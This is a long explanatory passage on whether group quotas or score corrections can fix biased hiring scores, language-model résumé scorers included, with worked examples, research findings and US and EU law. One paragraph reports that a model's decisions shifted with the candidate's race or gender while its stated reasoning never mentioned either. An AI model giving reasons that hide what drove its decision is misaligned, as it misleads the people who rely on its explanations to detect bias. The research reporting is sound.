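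### Measures that stand in for quality

Nobody observes latent utility, so researchers and employers use measures such as exam marks and interviews, which reflect preparation as well as ability. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) cites evidence that candidates from higher social classes often do better in interviews because they have more help preparing and more confidence.

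Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi used citations as true quality in their second test of ranking quotas. But citations depend on whose work other researchers notice. If researchers overlook women's papers, the citation counts already contain some of the bias that the test adds artificially. Total citations also grow with the length of a career, which puts a group that entered the field recently at a disadvantage.

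Past hires are a worse guide, because they reflect what the employer used to prefer. Managers' ratings are closer to the job, but they are still opinions. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023), in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, model a similar problem with film ratings, where some fans marked down the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* apparently because of its all-female cast. If a share x of viewers give the lowest mark of 1 regardless of quality, a film that deserves v gets an average of

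v(1 − x) + x

If a fifth of viewers are hostile, a film that deserves 8 gets 6.6 and one that deserves 5 gets 4.2. The films stay in the right order, so a quota could correct for the bias.

An employee, however, is usually rated by one manager, not thousands of people. If one manager in five gives everyone in group B the lowest mark, about a fifth of the group drops to the bottom whatever their merit. The average drop in rating is the same as for the films, but the ratings no longer show who in the group is best.

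Comparing two measures can expose a bias in one of them. In a large film dataset, Mehrotra and Vishnoi found that an algorithm's predicted relevance scores were up to three times higher for films with male leads than for other films in genres stereotypically associated with men. Viewers' ratings of the two groups were within 6% of each other in every genre. An employer could compare résumé scores with work samples in the same way. The comparison would miss any bias that both measures share, and viewers' ratings can be biased too, as in the *Ghostbusters* case.

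### One quota, two verdicts

The choice of measure can also decide whether a quota appears to help. Aminian and colleagues study an employer that considers candidates one after another. It has a rough idea of each person's value, pays for an interview to learn more, and stops when another interview isn't worth the cost. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, and Martin Weitzman solved it in 1979. In his solution, each candidate has an index σ, the value at which the expected gain from an interview just covers its cost c:

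E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

Suppose an interview costs 1. A candidate who is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 has an index of 8, because an even chance of gaining 2 over that index is worth 1, the cost of the interview. A candidate who is equally likely to be worth 7 or 5 has an index of 5. The employer should interview the riskier candidate first, although she is worth less on average, because it can turn her down if the interview goes badly.

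Aminian and colleagues prove that when the employer must hire equal numbers from each group on average, the best policy adds a fixed bonus to the value of everyone in group B, subtracts the same amount from the value of everyone in group A, and otherwise follows Weitzman's rule, with some random tie-breaking. This keeps each group's members in the same order.

Under a rule about interviews, which is closer to the Rooney Rule, the best policy instead treats interviews with group B as costing less than they do, and this can change the order within the group. If an interview costs 4.5, the safer of the two candidates above has the higher index, 1.5 against 1. If the employer counts the cost as 3, the riskier candidate has the higher index, 4 against 3.

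In the simulations, the employer could hire up to 20 of 60 candidates, 30 from each group. Both groups had the same distribution of true quality, but interviews understated group B's. With a β of about 1.43, an employer free to choose hired about ten more people from group A than from group B. Requiring equal numbers lowered the total value of the search by less than 6% when measured by interview results, but raised it when measured by true quality if the interviews were biased.

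The employer gains from the requirement if the score gap comes from biased interviews, and loses up to 6% if the interviews are accurate, which is a fairly small loss for such a large change in who gets hired. Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse* presents the result as evidence that quotas produce a better workforce in the long run, but that holds only if the groups are equally good to begin with, as the simulations assume.

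The requirement did clear harm when interviews were expensive (costs of 25 to 35 instead of 3 to 6) and the bias was extreme (β above about 3). The employer then left posts empty, because it preferred to equalize numbers by hiring fewer people from group A than to pay for interviews with people it expected to be weak. Chicago Booth gives the example of a company that must hire ten Black scientists with PhDs for every ten white ones, when only 5% of people with STEM PhDs were Black as of 2021. A lower minimum share reduces the problem, and reserving a place on a shortlist of fixed length avoids it because the employer can't comply by shortening the list.

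### When contributions don't add up

Adding up utilities makes sense if the people hired work separately. In a team, one person's skills may duplicate or complement another's. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (2015) explains that the people with the highest individual scores form the best team when contributions add up, but not necessarily otherwise.

An employer might judge a team of two by its best idea. A steady candidate always has an idea worth 6, while an erratic one has an idea worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. The best idea from two steady people is worth 6, but the best from two erratic people is worth 7.5 on average, because at least one of them succeeds three-quarters of the time. *Team Performance with Test Scores* includes a proof that individual tests can still find a nearly optimal team for such contests, provided they don't just measure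 each person's average performance. In this example, scoring each person on the better of two attempts would work.

The evidence on real teams is mixed. According to the review in *Synergistic Team Composition* (2019), some researchers found that the average cognitive ability of a team's members predicted its performance twice as well as the score of the best or worst member. Others found that teams have a "collective intelligence" that predicts performance but is not strongly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. Adding up scores may therefore be a reasonable approximation for only some kinds of work.

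A quota can be worth more than the sum of individual utilities implies if members of the same group duplicate one another's contributions. In the example at the start of this section, a second reserved place lowered the total from 31 to 29. Suppose instead that the groups speak different languages and each serves its own customers, with diminishing returns, so that people from one group with a combined utility of s contribute √s. The total is then √24 + √7, or 7.54, with one reserved place and √18 + √11, or 7.56, with two. The second place now slightly increases the total, which could not be predicted from individual scores alone, even if they were perfectly accurate.

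Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that when returns diminish, no fixed quota on groups, proportional or otherwise, can guarantee any particular fraction of the best possible value. One reason is that dividing everyone's scores by the same number can then change the order within a group.

Suppose a firm gets the full value of every analyst, but salespeople with a combined utility of s are worth only √s. It has reserved one place on its shortlist for group B, and nobody else on the shortlist works in sales. The group B candidates are an analyst with a utility of 6 and a salesperson with a utility of 16. The analyst is the better choice, because the salesperson adds only √16, or 4. If the scorer divides both utilities by 4, the analyst appears to add 1.5 and the salesperson √4, or 2. The firm then picks the salesperson and gets a third less value from the place than the analyst would have added.

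Mehrotra and Vishnoi propose making the two decisions separately. Their algorithm first uses group A's scores, which they assume are accurate, to set how many people to take from each category, such as analysts and salespeople. It then applies a proportional quota within each category. They prove that this comes close to the best possible value if the list is long enough, each person belongs to only one category, and group membership is unrelated to quality. But the required length is impractical. With three categories and two equal groups, their bound is millions of places, even ignoring constants.

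The method did much better in simulations. When choosing 50 songs from 250, it kept more than 95% of the value available without bias, even with a β above 100. Ignoring the groups lost up to 12% when β was above 10. On the film data, the method beat both a proportional quota and no quota by at least 3% for 14 of 31 genre combinations, and it did about as well or better for more than 87% of them. An employer that draws up a separate shortlist for each job already uses much of this method, because it decides how many analysts it needs before it looks at the scores.

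### When candidates respond to what they expect

How hard people study for exams or train for jobs depends on what they expect in return. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) model this in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, using an unbiased scorer. Each candidate attaches some value to being selected and chooses how much effort to make. Effort raises the candidate's real merit but is a burden. Members of group B value selection less, perhaps because they expect lower pay in the same job.

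With many candidates, everyone faces the same bar. In the simplest version, where effort is the only source of merit, candidates make just enough effort to reach the bar if selection is worth more to them than that effort, and otherwise make none. The bar settles where the number of candidates who find it worth reaching equals the number of places.

Suppose the groups are equally large, the employer selects one candidate in ten, and the values in group A are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If group B has the same values, the bar for selection is 0.9. If group B's values are 85% as high, the bar drops to about 0.83, and the employer selects 17% of group A but less than 3% of group B. At 80%, nobody in group B tries, and the bar drops to 0.8 because group A faces less competition. The employer then ends up with less capable people, even though every score is accurate.

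Selecting the top tenth of each group separately changes how hard people work. When group B's values are 80% of group A's, the formulas give a bar of 0.9 for group A and 0.72 for group B. The average merit of those selected is 0.81, up from 0.8 without a quota. A quota can improve the list here because merit isn't fixed, whereas in the Kleinberg-Raghavan model it can't when the scores are accurate. The benefit disappears if the groups' values are too far apart. At 50%, the quota lowers average merit from 0.8 to about 0.68.

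A biased scorer can discourage people in the same way if they expect the bias. Suppose both groups value selection equally, but the scorer divides group B's merit by 1.25. Members of group B then have to work 1.25 times as hard to reach the bar, and again none of them try. With separate selection, they compete only with one another, so the bias doesn't matter. The people selected from both groups reach 0.9, and the quota recovers the entire loss. This requires candidates to know about the quota before they start to prepare.

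A third possible explanation for the gap in the IIT exam is that women value qualifying less than men do. In 2024, 28.9% of the men and 19.4% of the women who took the exam qualified. Celis and colleagues calculate that the model reproduces these rates if women value qualifying about 88% as much as men do. They chose that number to fit the gap, so the fit is not evidence that the explanation is right. If it is right, the scores are accurate and correcting them would be a mistake, but women would score higher if they expected to benefit more from a place.

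Language models may influence those expectations. Celis and colleagues cite studies in which models gave different job or salary recommendations to equally qualified people from different groups. Members of a group who act on discouraging advice may prepare less and therefore be weaker candidates by the time they apply. A name-swap audit of the employer's scoring model would not detect this effect.

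## Group labels and the law on using them

To apply a quota, an employer has to know which applicants belong to group B. In the examples so far, every applicant has had a correct label. Real employers often have labels for only some applicants, or have to guess, and the law may forbid them to use even correct labels.

### Asking and guessing

The simplest way to get group labels is to ask applicants, but many decline to answer. Only about 40% stated their race in the pymetrics data. Reserving places for a group also gives people a reason to falsely claim to belong to it.

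The alternative is to infer the group from other information. In the United States, the usual tool for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BISG with language models on voters who had stated their race. In a Florida sample with equal numbers from four groups, BISG was right for 68% of voters and Gemini 3 Flash for 84%. BISG correctly identified 49% of Black voters, and Gemini 82%.

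BISG also tends to label members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as White, so Black applicants who live there would be less likely to get a place reserved for Black applicants. Language models reduce this problem but can introduce others. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the study's North Carolina voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. An older tool, pyethnicity, labelled all of them and was slightly more accurate on the half that Haiku labelled. Haiku disproportionately failed to label older Black voters.

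Guessing race from names may sometimes be more useful for correcting a biased score than these figures suggest. If a scorer's bias depends only on names, it doesn't mark down a Black applicant whose name it associates with White people, so she doesn't need a reserved place. Under a quota based on self-reported race, she would rank above the Black applicants who were marked down and could take the place meant to correct their scores. But if the scorer's bias also depends on colleges, clubs and addresses, as it may, a label based only on names would miss some of the people marked down.

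### What missing and wrong labels cost

If the applicant worth 9 in the eight-candidate example doesn't state her group, a single reserved place goes to the applicant worth 7, and the shortlist is worth 31 instead of 33. With two reserved places, the shortlist is worth 30 instead of 34.

In the earlier example with 1,000 evenly spread applicants in each group, 400 places and β = 2, reserving half the places for group B raises the value of the list from 320 to 360. If only 40% of group B have labels, filling the 200 reserved places from those 400 people raises the value only to 330, which is a quarter of the possible gain. Cutting the quota to 80 places, which matches the labelled members' share of the whole pool, raises the value to about 341. These figures assume that strong and weak candidates are equally likely to state their group.

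Wrong labels cause a different problem, because reserved places can go to members of group A. If the software labels the group A applicant worth 3 as a member of group B, the biased shortlist of 10, 8, 6 and 3 already appears to satisfy the rule, so a single reserved place leaves the shortlist unchanged and its total at 27. In general, members of group A whom the software puts in group B still have their full scores, so they rank above most of the real members of group B and take reserved places first.

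Here is the effect in the 400-place example, with the same error rate in both groups and 200 places reserved for people labelled as group B:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Reserved places taken by group A | Value of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 360 |
| 5% | 29 | 355 |
| 15% | 85 | 345 |
| 30% | 159 | 328 |
| 50% | 200 | 320 |

At an error rate of 15%, 15% of the people labelled as group B really belong to group A, but they take 43% of the reserved places. Mehrotra and Celis (2020) describe this distortion in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*. When group A has higher scores, the higher someone labelled as group B scores, the more likely they are to belong to group A. An employer that estimates the reliability of its labels should therefore do so at the top of the list, not across the whole pool.

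Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested one of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms on rankings of chess players, startup founders and equestrians, using labels inferred from names and faces. In the founders' ranking, one tool labelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or White. The algorithm therefore counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-scoring ones to very high positions. With another tool's labels, the re-ranked list of chess players represented the groups less fairly than the original list.

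The lists' quality hardly changed when measured by the original scores, but this is weak evidence about latent utility if those scores are biased. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate.

### Ranking with probabilities instead of labels

An employer can also record the probability that an applicant belongs to a group, such as a 70% chance of belonging to group B. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) worked out how closely a ranking can meet a quota using these probabilities. They assume that the probabilities are correct and that each person's group membership is independent of everyone else's.

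Their method limits the *expected* number of people from each group in every prefix, with some slack. For equal representation of two groups, the target is at most k/2 people from each in the first k positions. With high probability, their ranking exceeds this target by a factor of at most about

1 + 1/√k

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do much better.

When group labels are uncertain, chance makes quotas unreliable at the top of a ranking, where position matters most. Suppose every applicant is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. However the employer orders them, the first two will belong to the same group half the time. Among the first 100, the expected number from each group is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, or 5% of the positions. Among the first 400, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of 10, or 2.5% of the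 positions.

In a simulation where 40% of the people labelled as minority members really belonged to the majority, standard fair-ranking algorithms produced less balanced rankings than ranking without a quota did. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method produced the most balanced rankings and kept at least 98% of the value.

They measured that value by the scores, which they assume are accurate. If the scores are biased, a list can have the right group numbers without recovering the lost utility. In the 400-place example, when 15% of labels are wrong, the employer would have to reserve about 293 places for people labelled as group B to get 200 actual members. The list would then be worth 341, slightly less than the 345 from reserving only 200, because the extra places bring in more members of group B but push out stronger members of group A.

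An employer without group labels could add random noise to the ranking. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) found that this can improve the balance between groups that a quota doesn't cover. But a little noise would not help if the scorer has put group B far below everyone else, and a lot of noise would disrupt the order within both groups.

### People who belong to two groups

An employer that sets one quota for women and another for Black applicants can fail to correct the biases against them, because some applicants belong to both groups. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) show this in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*.

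Suppose a scorer divides utilities by 10 for women and by 10 for Black applicants, and so by 100 for Black women. Two people from each of four groups apply, and the employer shortlists four of the eight.

| Applicants | Latent utilities | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10, 6 | 10, 6 |
| White women | 10, 6 | 1, 0.6 |
| Black men | 10, 6 | 1, 0.6 |
| Black women | 10, 6 | 0.1, 0.06 |

The best shortlist takes the stronger person from each group and is worth 40. These are the results under different rules:

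| Rule | Shortlist | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No quota | both White men, best White woman, best Black man | 36 |
| At least one woman and one Black applicant | the same | 36 |
| At least two women and two Black applicants | both White men, both Black women | 32 |
| At least one from each of the four groups | best of each | 40 |

If one place is reserved for women and one for Black applicants, a White woman and a Black man satisfy both quotas, and the list has no Black women. Doubling the quotas causes the opposite mistake, because two Black women can fill both quotas, which leaves room for two White men, whose scores are far higher than anyone else's. The stronger White woman and Black man lose their places to people worth 6. No other pair of separate quotas gives more than 36.

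Mehrotra and colleagues prove that separate quotas for each attribute still lose value in large pools. If utilities are evenly spread, four groups are equal in size and half the applicants are selected, separate quotas achieve at most 8/9 of the best possible value under extreme bias. Quotas on each combination of attributes, set close to that combination's share of the pool, recover almost all the value whenever the groups share the same continuous distribution of utility. As with two groups, the employer needs to know only the size of each group, not the strength of the bias.

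The difference is smaller in practice than in the extreme case. If both bias factors are 2 in the same large pool, the list has about 92% of its best possible value without quotas and 99.6% with separate quotas of one half. Quotas on combinations also need labels for both attributes and enough places for every group. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, so a shortlist of four can't include them all.

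### What Title VII allows

In the United States, the main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them from classifying applicants in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" on those grounds.

In 1991 Congress added a more specific ban, under which employers may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race or sex. Congress was targeting *race norming*. Public employment offices had been reporting applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. Sorting all applicants by these percentiles is almost the same as ranking each group separately and merging the lists in proportion,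 as a proportional prefix quota does.

Reserving places on a shortlist doesn't change the scores, but it can still produce different cutoffs for each group. With two reserved places in the eight-candidate example, the lowest score on the shortlist is 8 for group A and 2.1 for group B. Someone challenging the quota could argue that these different cutoffs break the 1991 ban. The employer could reply that a language model's score for a résumé isn't a test, or that a shortlist isn't a hiring decision, though the ban covers the "selection or referral" of applicants.

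Older Supreme Court decisions give employers some freedom to consider group membership. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court let a California county agency promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. The agency had almost no women in its skilled jobs and treated sex as one factor among several. Later decisions are less favourable to employers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled that New Haven could not discard promotion exam results just because White firefighters had done better, unless it had a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim.

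The legality of an interview rule may depend on whether it takes a place from anyone. Bernstein noted that federal guidance has let employers widen the pool, and an NFL team can comply with the Rooney Rule by adding two interviews to its list. If the shortlist has a fixed length, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, reserving a place removes someone whenever it changes the list, and that person may have a legal claim.

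| Practice | Status under US federal employment law |
|---|---|
| Adjusting test scores by race or sex | Settled: unlawful |
| Filling a fixed share of jobs by race or sex | Unlawful except in narrow cases, such as court-ordered remedies |
| Reserving a place by race or sex on a shortlist of fixed length | Contested |
| Adding interviews by race or sex without removing anyone | Contested, but easier to defend |
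| Favouring older or disabled applicants | Generally lawful |

The last row matters for language models because Wang and colleagues found the clearest markdown in current models for disabled applicants. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without disabilities can't bring a claim that an employer favoured disabled people. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. So American employers have the most legal freedom to use quotas for disabled people and older workers, two groups that Rooney Rules seldom cover.

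### The dispute over diverse slates

Federal agencies now oppose interview rules based on race or sex. In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in guidance that decisions about whom to place on a candidate "slate" can be discriminatory. In July 2025, the Justice Department gave racially diverse slate policies as an example of an unlawful practice in a memo to organizations that receive federal money. Neither document has the force of a statute or a court ruling.

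In 2026, the Justice Department accused the EEOC of violating civil rights law, saying the agency's guidelines had effectively pressed employers to consider race in hiring and promotion (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*). Civil rights advocates fear that the department's opinion will make discrimination harder to prove (Hill, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*, 2026).

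States disagree over diversity policies. Florida's attorney general is investigating the NFL over its hiring rules, while 19 states and Washington, D.C., sued to block a March 26 executive order against "racially discriminatory" diversity activities by government contractors, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. The Justice Department has sued Minnesota over the state's affirmative action policy for hiring. In September it asked the court to let it amend its complaint, which Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) describes as a retreat.

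The EEOC has proposed to stop requiring large employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026) records the objections of 22 attorneys general, who argue that employers and agencies use the figures to find discrimination. Ending the reports would leave less data for checking whether a screening system had changed who gets hired, but it would not remove labels from applications, because the reports cover employees.

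Brian Flores, a former head coach, is also suing the NFL and several teams for racial discrimination. Unlike Florida, which claims that the Rooney Rule itself discriminates, he claims that teams discriminated despite it. Law360's *Teams In Flores' Bias Suit Take Arbitration Denial To 2nd Circ* reports that three of the teams have appealed a ruling that refused to send their part of the case to arbitration. On November 30, Kaplan (2026), in *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents*, reported that the league was opposing the release of notes from a 2018 diversity event. Stearns (2025), in *Stephen Miller-Backed Group Files Federal Complaint Against NFL 49ers Over DEI*, describes a separate complaint to the EEOC about one team's diversity programs, not the league's rule.

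### The Workday case

An employer that avoids quotas may still face a lawsuit over the scores. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

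In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily approved a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss claims under California law, reasoning that Workday's headquarters there gave them a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

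Workday opposed those classes on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

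Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over contained no ages. Without such labels, neither side can measure a markdown, let alone choose a quota to correct it.

### Positive action in the European Union

European Union law is more open to such rules, at least for sex. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets member states adopt "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex at work. The directive on racial equality similarly allows measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. Neither provision requires employers to use quotas, and national law determines much of what a private employer may do.

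The EU's Court of Justice has limited when employers can give preference to women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions in individual cases. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified woman ahead of a better qualified man. *Badeck* (2000) is the decision closest to the Rooney Rule because it concerned interviews, which offer a chance of a job but don't decide who gets it. The Court accepted guaranteed interviews for qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented.

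EU data protection law tightly restricts the processing of sensitive data, which includes group labels such as ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk. Article 10(5) of the Act, in its original form, lets the *providers* of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

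This exception suits a vendor that audits and repairs its model. It is a weaker basis for a racial quota, because an employer would have to process every new applicant's ethnicity indefinitely and is usually the system's user, not its provider.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users and to AI systems that are not high risk. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk recruitment systems from August 2, 2026, to no later than December 2, 2027. Employers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original wording or date.

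### Discrimination or a corrected measurement

Opponents of these quotas argue that the law protects individuals. The applicant who loses a place on the shortlist did nothing wrong, and the employer removes him because of his race or sex. Improving the average quality of shortlists doesn't help him. The audits also strengthen the opponents' case, because they found that most recent models don't mark down Black or female applicants. Even where a model's scores are wrong, an employer could try to fix the scorer without giving anyone a place because of race.

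Defenders reply that the original list already depended on group membership. In the eight-candidate example, the applicants worth 6 and 3 are on the shortlist only because the scorer marked down the applicants worth 9 and 7. Reserving two places removes only applicants whom an accurate scorer would not have shortlisted. Defenders therefore argue that it is discriminatory to treat the biased scores as a neutral starting point.

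That argument does not justify a third reserved place, which would remove the applicant worth 8, who would have made the list under accurate scores. An employer that sets its quota in advance will sometimes exclude such an applicant by chance, even if the quota is right on average. The defence is therefore strongest when the employer has evidence that its own scorer marks down the group, and when the quota is no larger than that error justifies. *Ricci* suggests that American courts would want strong evidence, and *Abrahamsson* suggests that European courts would ask who is really better qualified, so a general belief that algorithms are biased would not be enough for either.

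## Quotas compared with correcting the scores

An employer with evidence that its model scores a group too low can reserve places for that group, or it can correct the scores and shortlist the candidates who then rank highest. Kleinberg and Raghavan justify reserving places by arguing that hiring committees can't or won't correct themselves. But an employer can change a model's input, its instructions and sometimes its internal workings. Whether the employer still needs a quota depends on how much of the bias these changes remove.

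### Removing names and other signals

The simplest correction is to delete each applicant's name before the model reads the application. The employer doesn't need group labels or an estimate of the bias. But this removes only the bias that comes from names, and most résumés contain other clues to the applicant's group.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much those clues matter in Singapore. For each of 100 job adverts, they had a language model write a résumé without a name. They then made 40 copies of each résumé, changing only the languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies at the end to suggest a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. Models asked to guess the person's ethnicity and gender scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from activities and hobbies.

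The clues also affected the results. When 18 models scored the copies out of 100, the average group reached the top score in about 30% of jobs, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight groups averaged about six percentage points. That is an impact ratio of roughly 0.8, or a β of about 1.1 with δ = 1. Chance alone would produce some gap, but the models largely agreed on the order, with Chinese men near the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom.

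Some of these details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But Tan and colleagues also compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that didn't ask for a particular language. The version listing Chinese won most often in all four models they tested.

The employer could delete more than the name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that software can remove names, nationalities and declared languages by rule because they have their own fields. Clues in ordinary prose are harder to remove, and deleting languages would be a mistake for a clinic that needs a Tamil speaker.

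Gaps also remain in real applications after masking. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025) hid the personal details in about 10,000 applications and told nine language models not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected traits. The impact ratio between the lowest- and highest-scoring racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. With GPT-4o, Native American applicants scored lowest and Asian applicants highest, while Black and White applicants were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. Because these were different people with different careers, the gaps may come from remaining clues, real differences in the pool or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model performed best in the comparison.

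A partial correction can still improve the shortlist. Suppose that deleting names in the eight-candidate example raised group B's scores from 0.3 to 0.6 times their latent utility. The group B applicant with a utility of 9 would then score 5.4 and replace the applicant with a utility of 3. This would raise the shortlist's total utility from 27 to 33, the same total as with one reserved place.

Deleting names can also make a bias uneven when the model had been lowering the scores of everyone in a group equally, because it may then lower only the scores of members whose résumés reveal their group in other ways. Any places reserved for the group will then tend to go to members whose résumés don't reveal it.

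### Averaging over swapped names

Instead of deleting names, the employer can score every application twice, once under a name that signals group A and once under a name that signals group B, and use the average. Suppose the whole markdown in the eight-candidate example comes from names. The applicant with a latent utility of 10 then scores 10 and 3, for an average of 6.5, and the applicant with a latent utility of 9 scores 9 and 2.7, for an average of 5.85. Every average is 0.65 times the applicant's latent utility, so the applicants are ranked correctly. The employer doesn't have to know who belongs to group B, or even which group the model underrates.

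*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) supports this with a theorem. If a predictor must give the same answer whichever group a person belongs to, the most accurate method is to average the best unrestricted predictions for the person as they are and as they would have been in the other group. The theorem requires the true alternative version of the person, including everything else that would have been different. Changing only the name on a résumé doesn't produce that version. If the model marks people down for their college, for example, the scores under both names include that penalty.

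Unlike a quota, deleting and averaging both correct errors that names cause within a group, such as the gap Roy and colleagues found between two surnames on the same résumé.

A name-swap audit that uses the same names can't test the averaging, because the averaging makes the gap between those names zero by construction. A useful test would change other clues, such as colleges or hobbies, and check whether the better candidates rank higher than before.

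### Telling the model to ignore group

An instruction to disregard race and gender is easy to add and requires no labels. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

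GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt included Meta's description of its culture. For Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates and women. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity hardly changed the bias.

Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signalled group changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so the reasoning didn't help detect the gap. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a short explanation didn't reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

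These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gap in newer models. But many audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, use short prompts, so an employer should audit the full prompt it plans to use.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model instead of the prompt. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. The researchers gave the model examples that signalled Black or White people and averaged the activations for each group. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gives a direction u that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

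The edit moves every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is how far v extends along u. If White candidates average 3 on this measure and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every layer and to every piece of the text.

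In the four open-weight models they tested, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every scenario and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The models had favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. So the edit can correct for clues that remain after the employer deletes or swaps names. An earlier method, described by Nguyen and Tan (2025) in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, removed only about half the bias from two small models, and its edits transferred poorly from one prompt to another.

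Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, to measure how much the correction reduced the models' general performance. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. But MMLU doesn't test whether a model still puts candidates in the right order.

The employer also needs access to the model's internals, which the developers of most leading commercial models don't provide. It needs example texts for every group it wants to protect, though not the applicants' group labels. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White people, and men and women.

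### Percentiles within each group

An employer can also leave the model unchanged and rank candidates by their percentile within their own group. Congress banned this practice, known as race norming, for employment tests in 1991.

Suppose the employer takes the top share p of each group. With n applicants in group A and αn in group B, it gets pn people from group A and pαn from group B. Group B's share of the list is

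pαn / (pn + pαn) = α / (1 + α) = q\*

for any p. So wherever a recruiter stops reading, group B has its share of the pool, give or take one person. A proportional prefix quota has the same target, and both methods keep each group's members in order of score. If the model underrates group B so badly that its members get only the places the quota forces, the two methods put each of them within one position of the same place.

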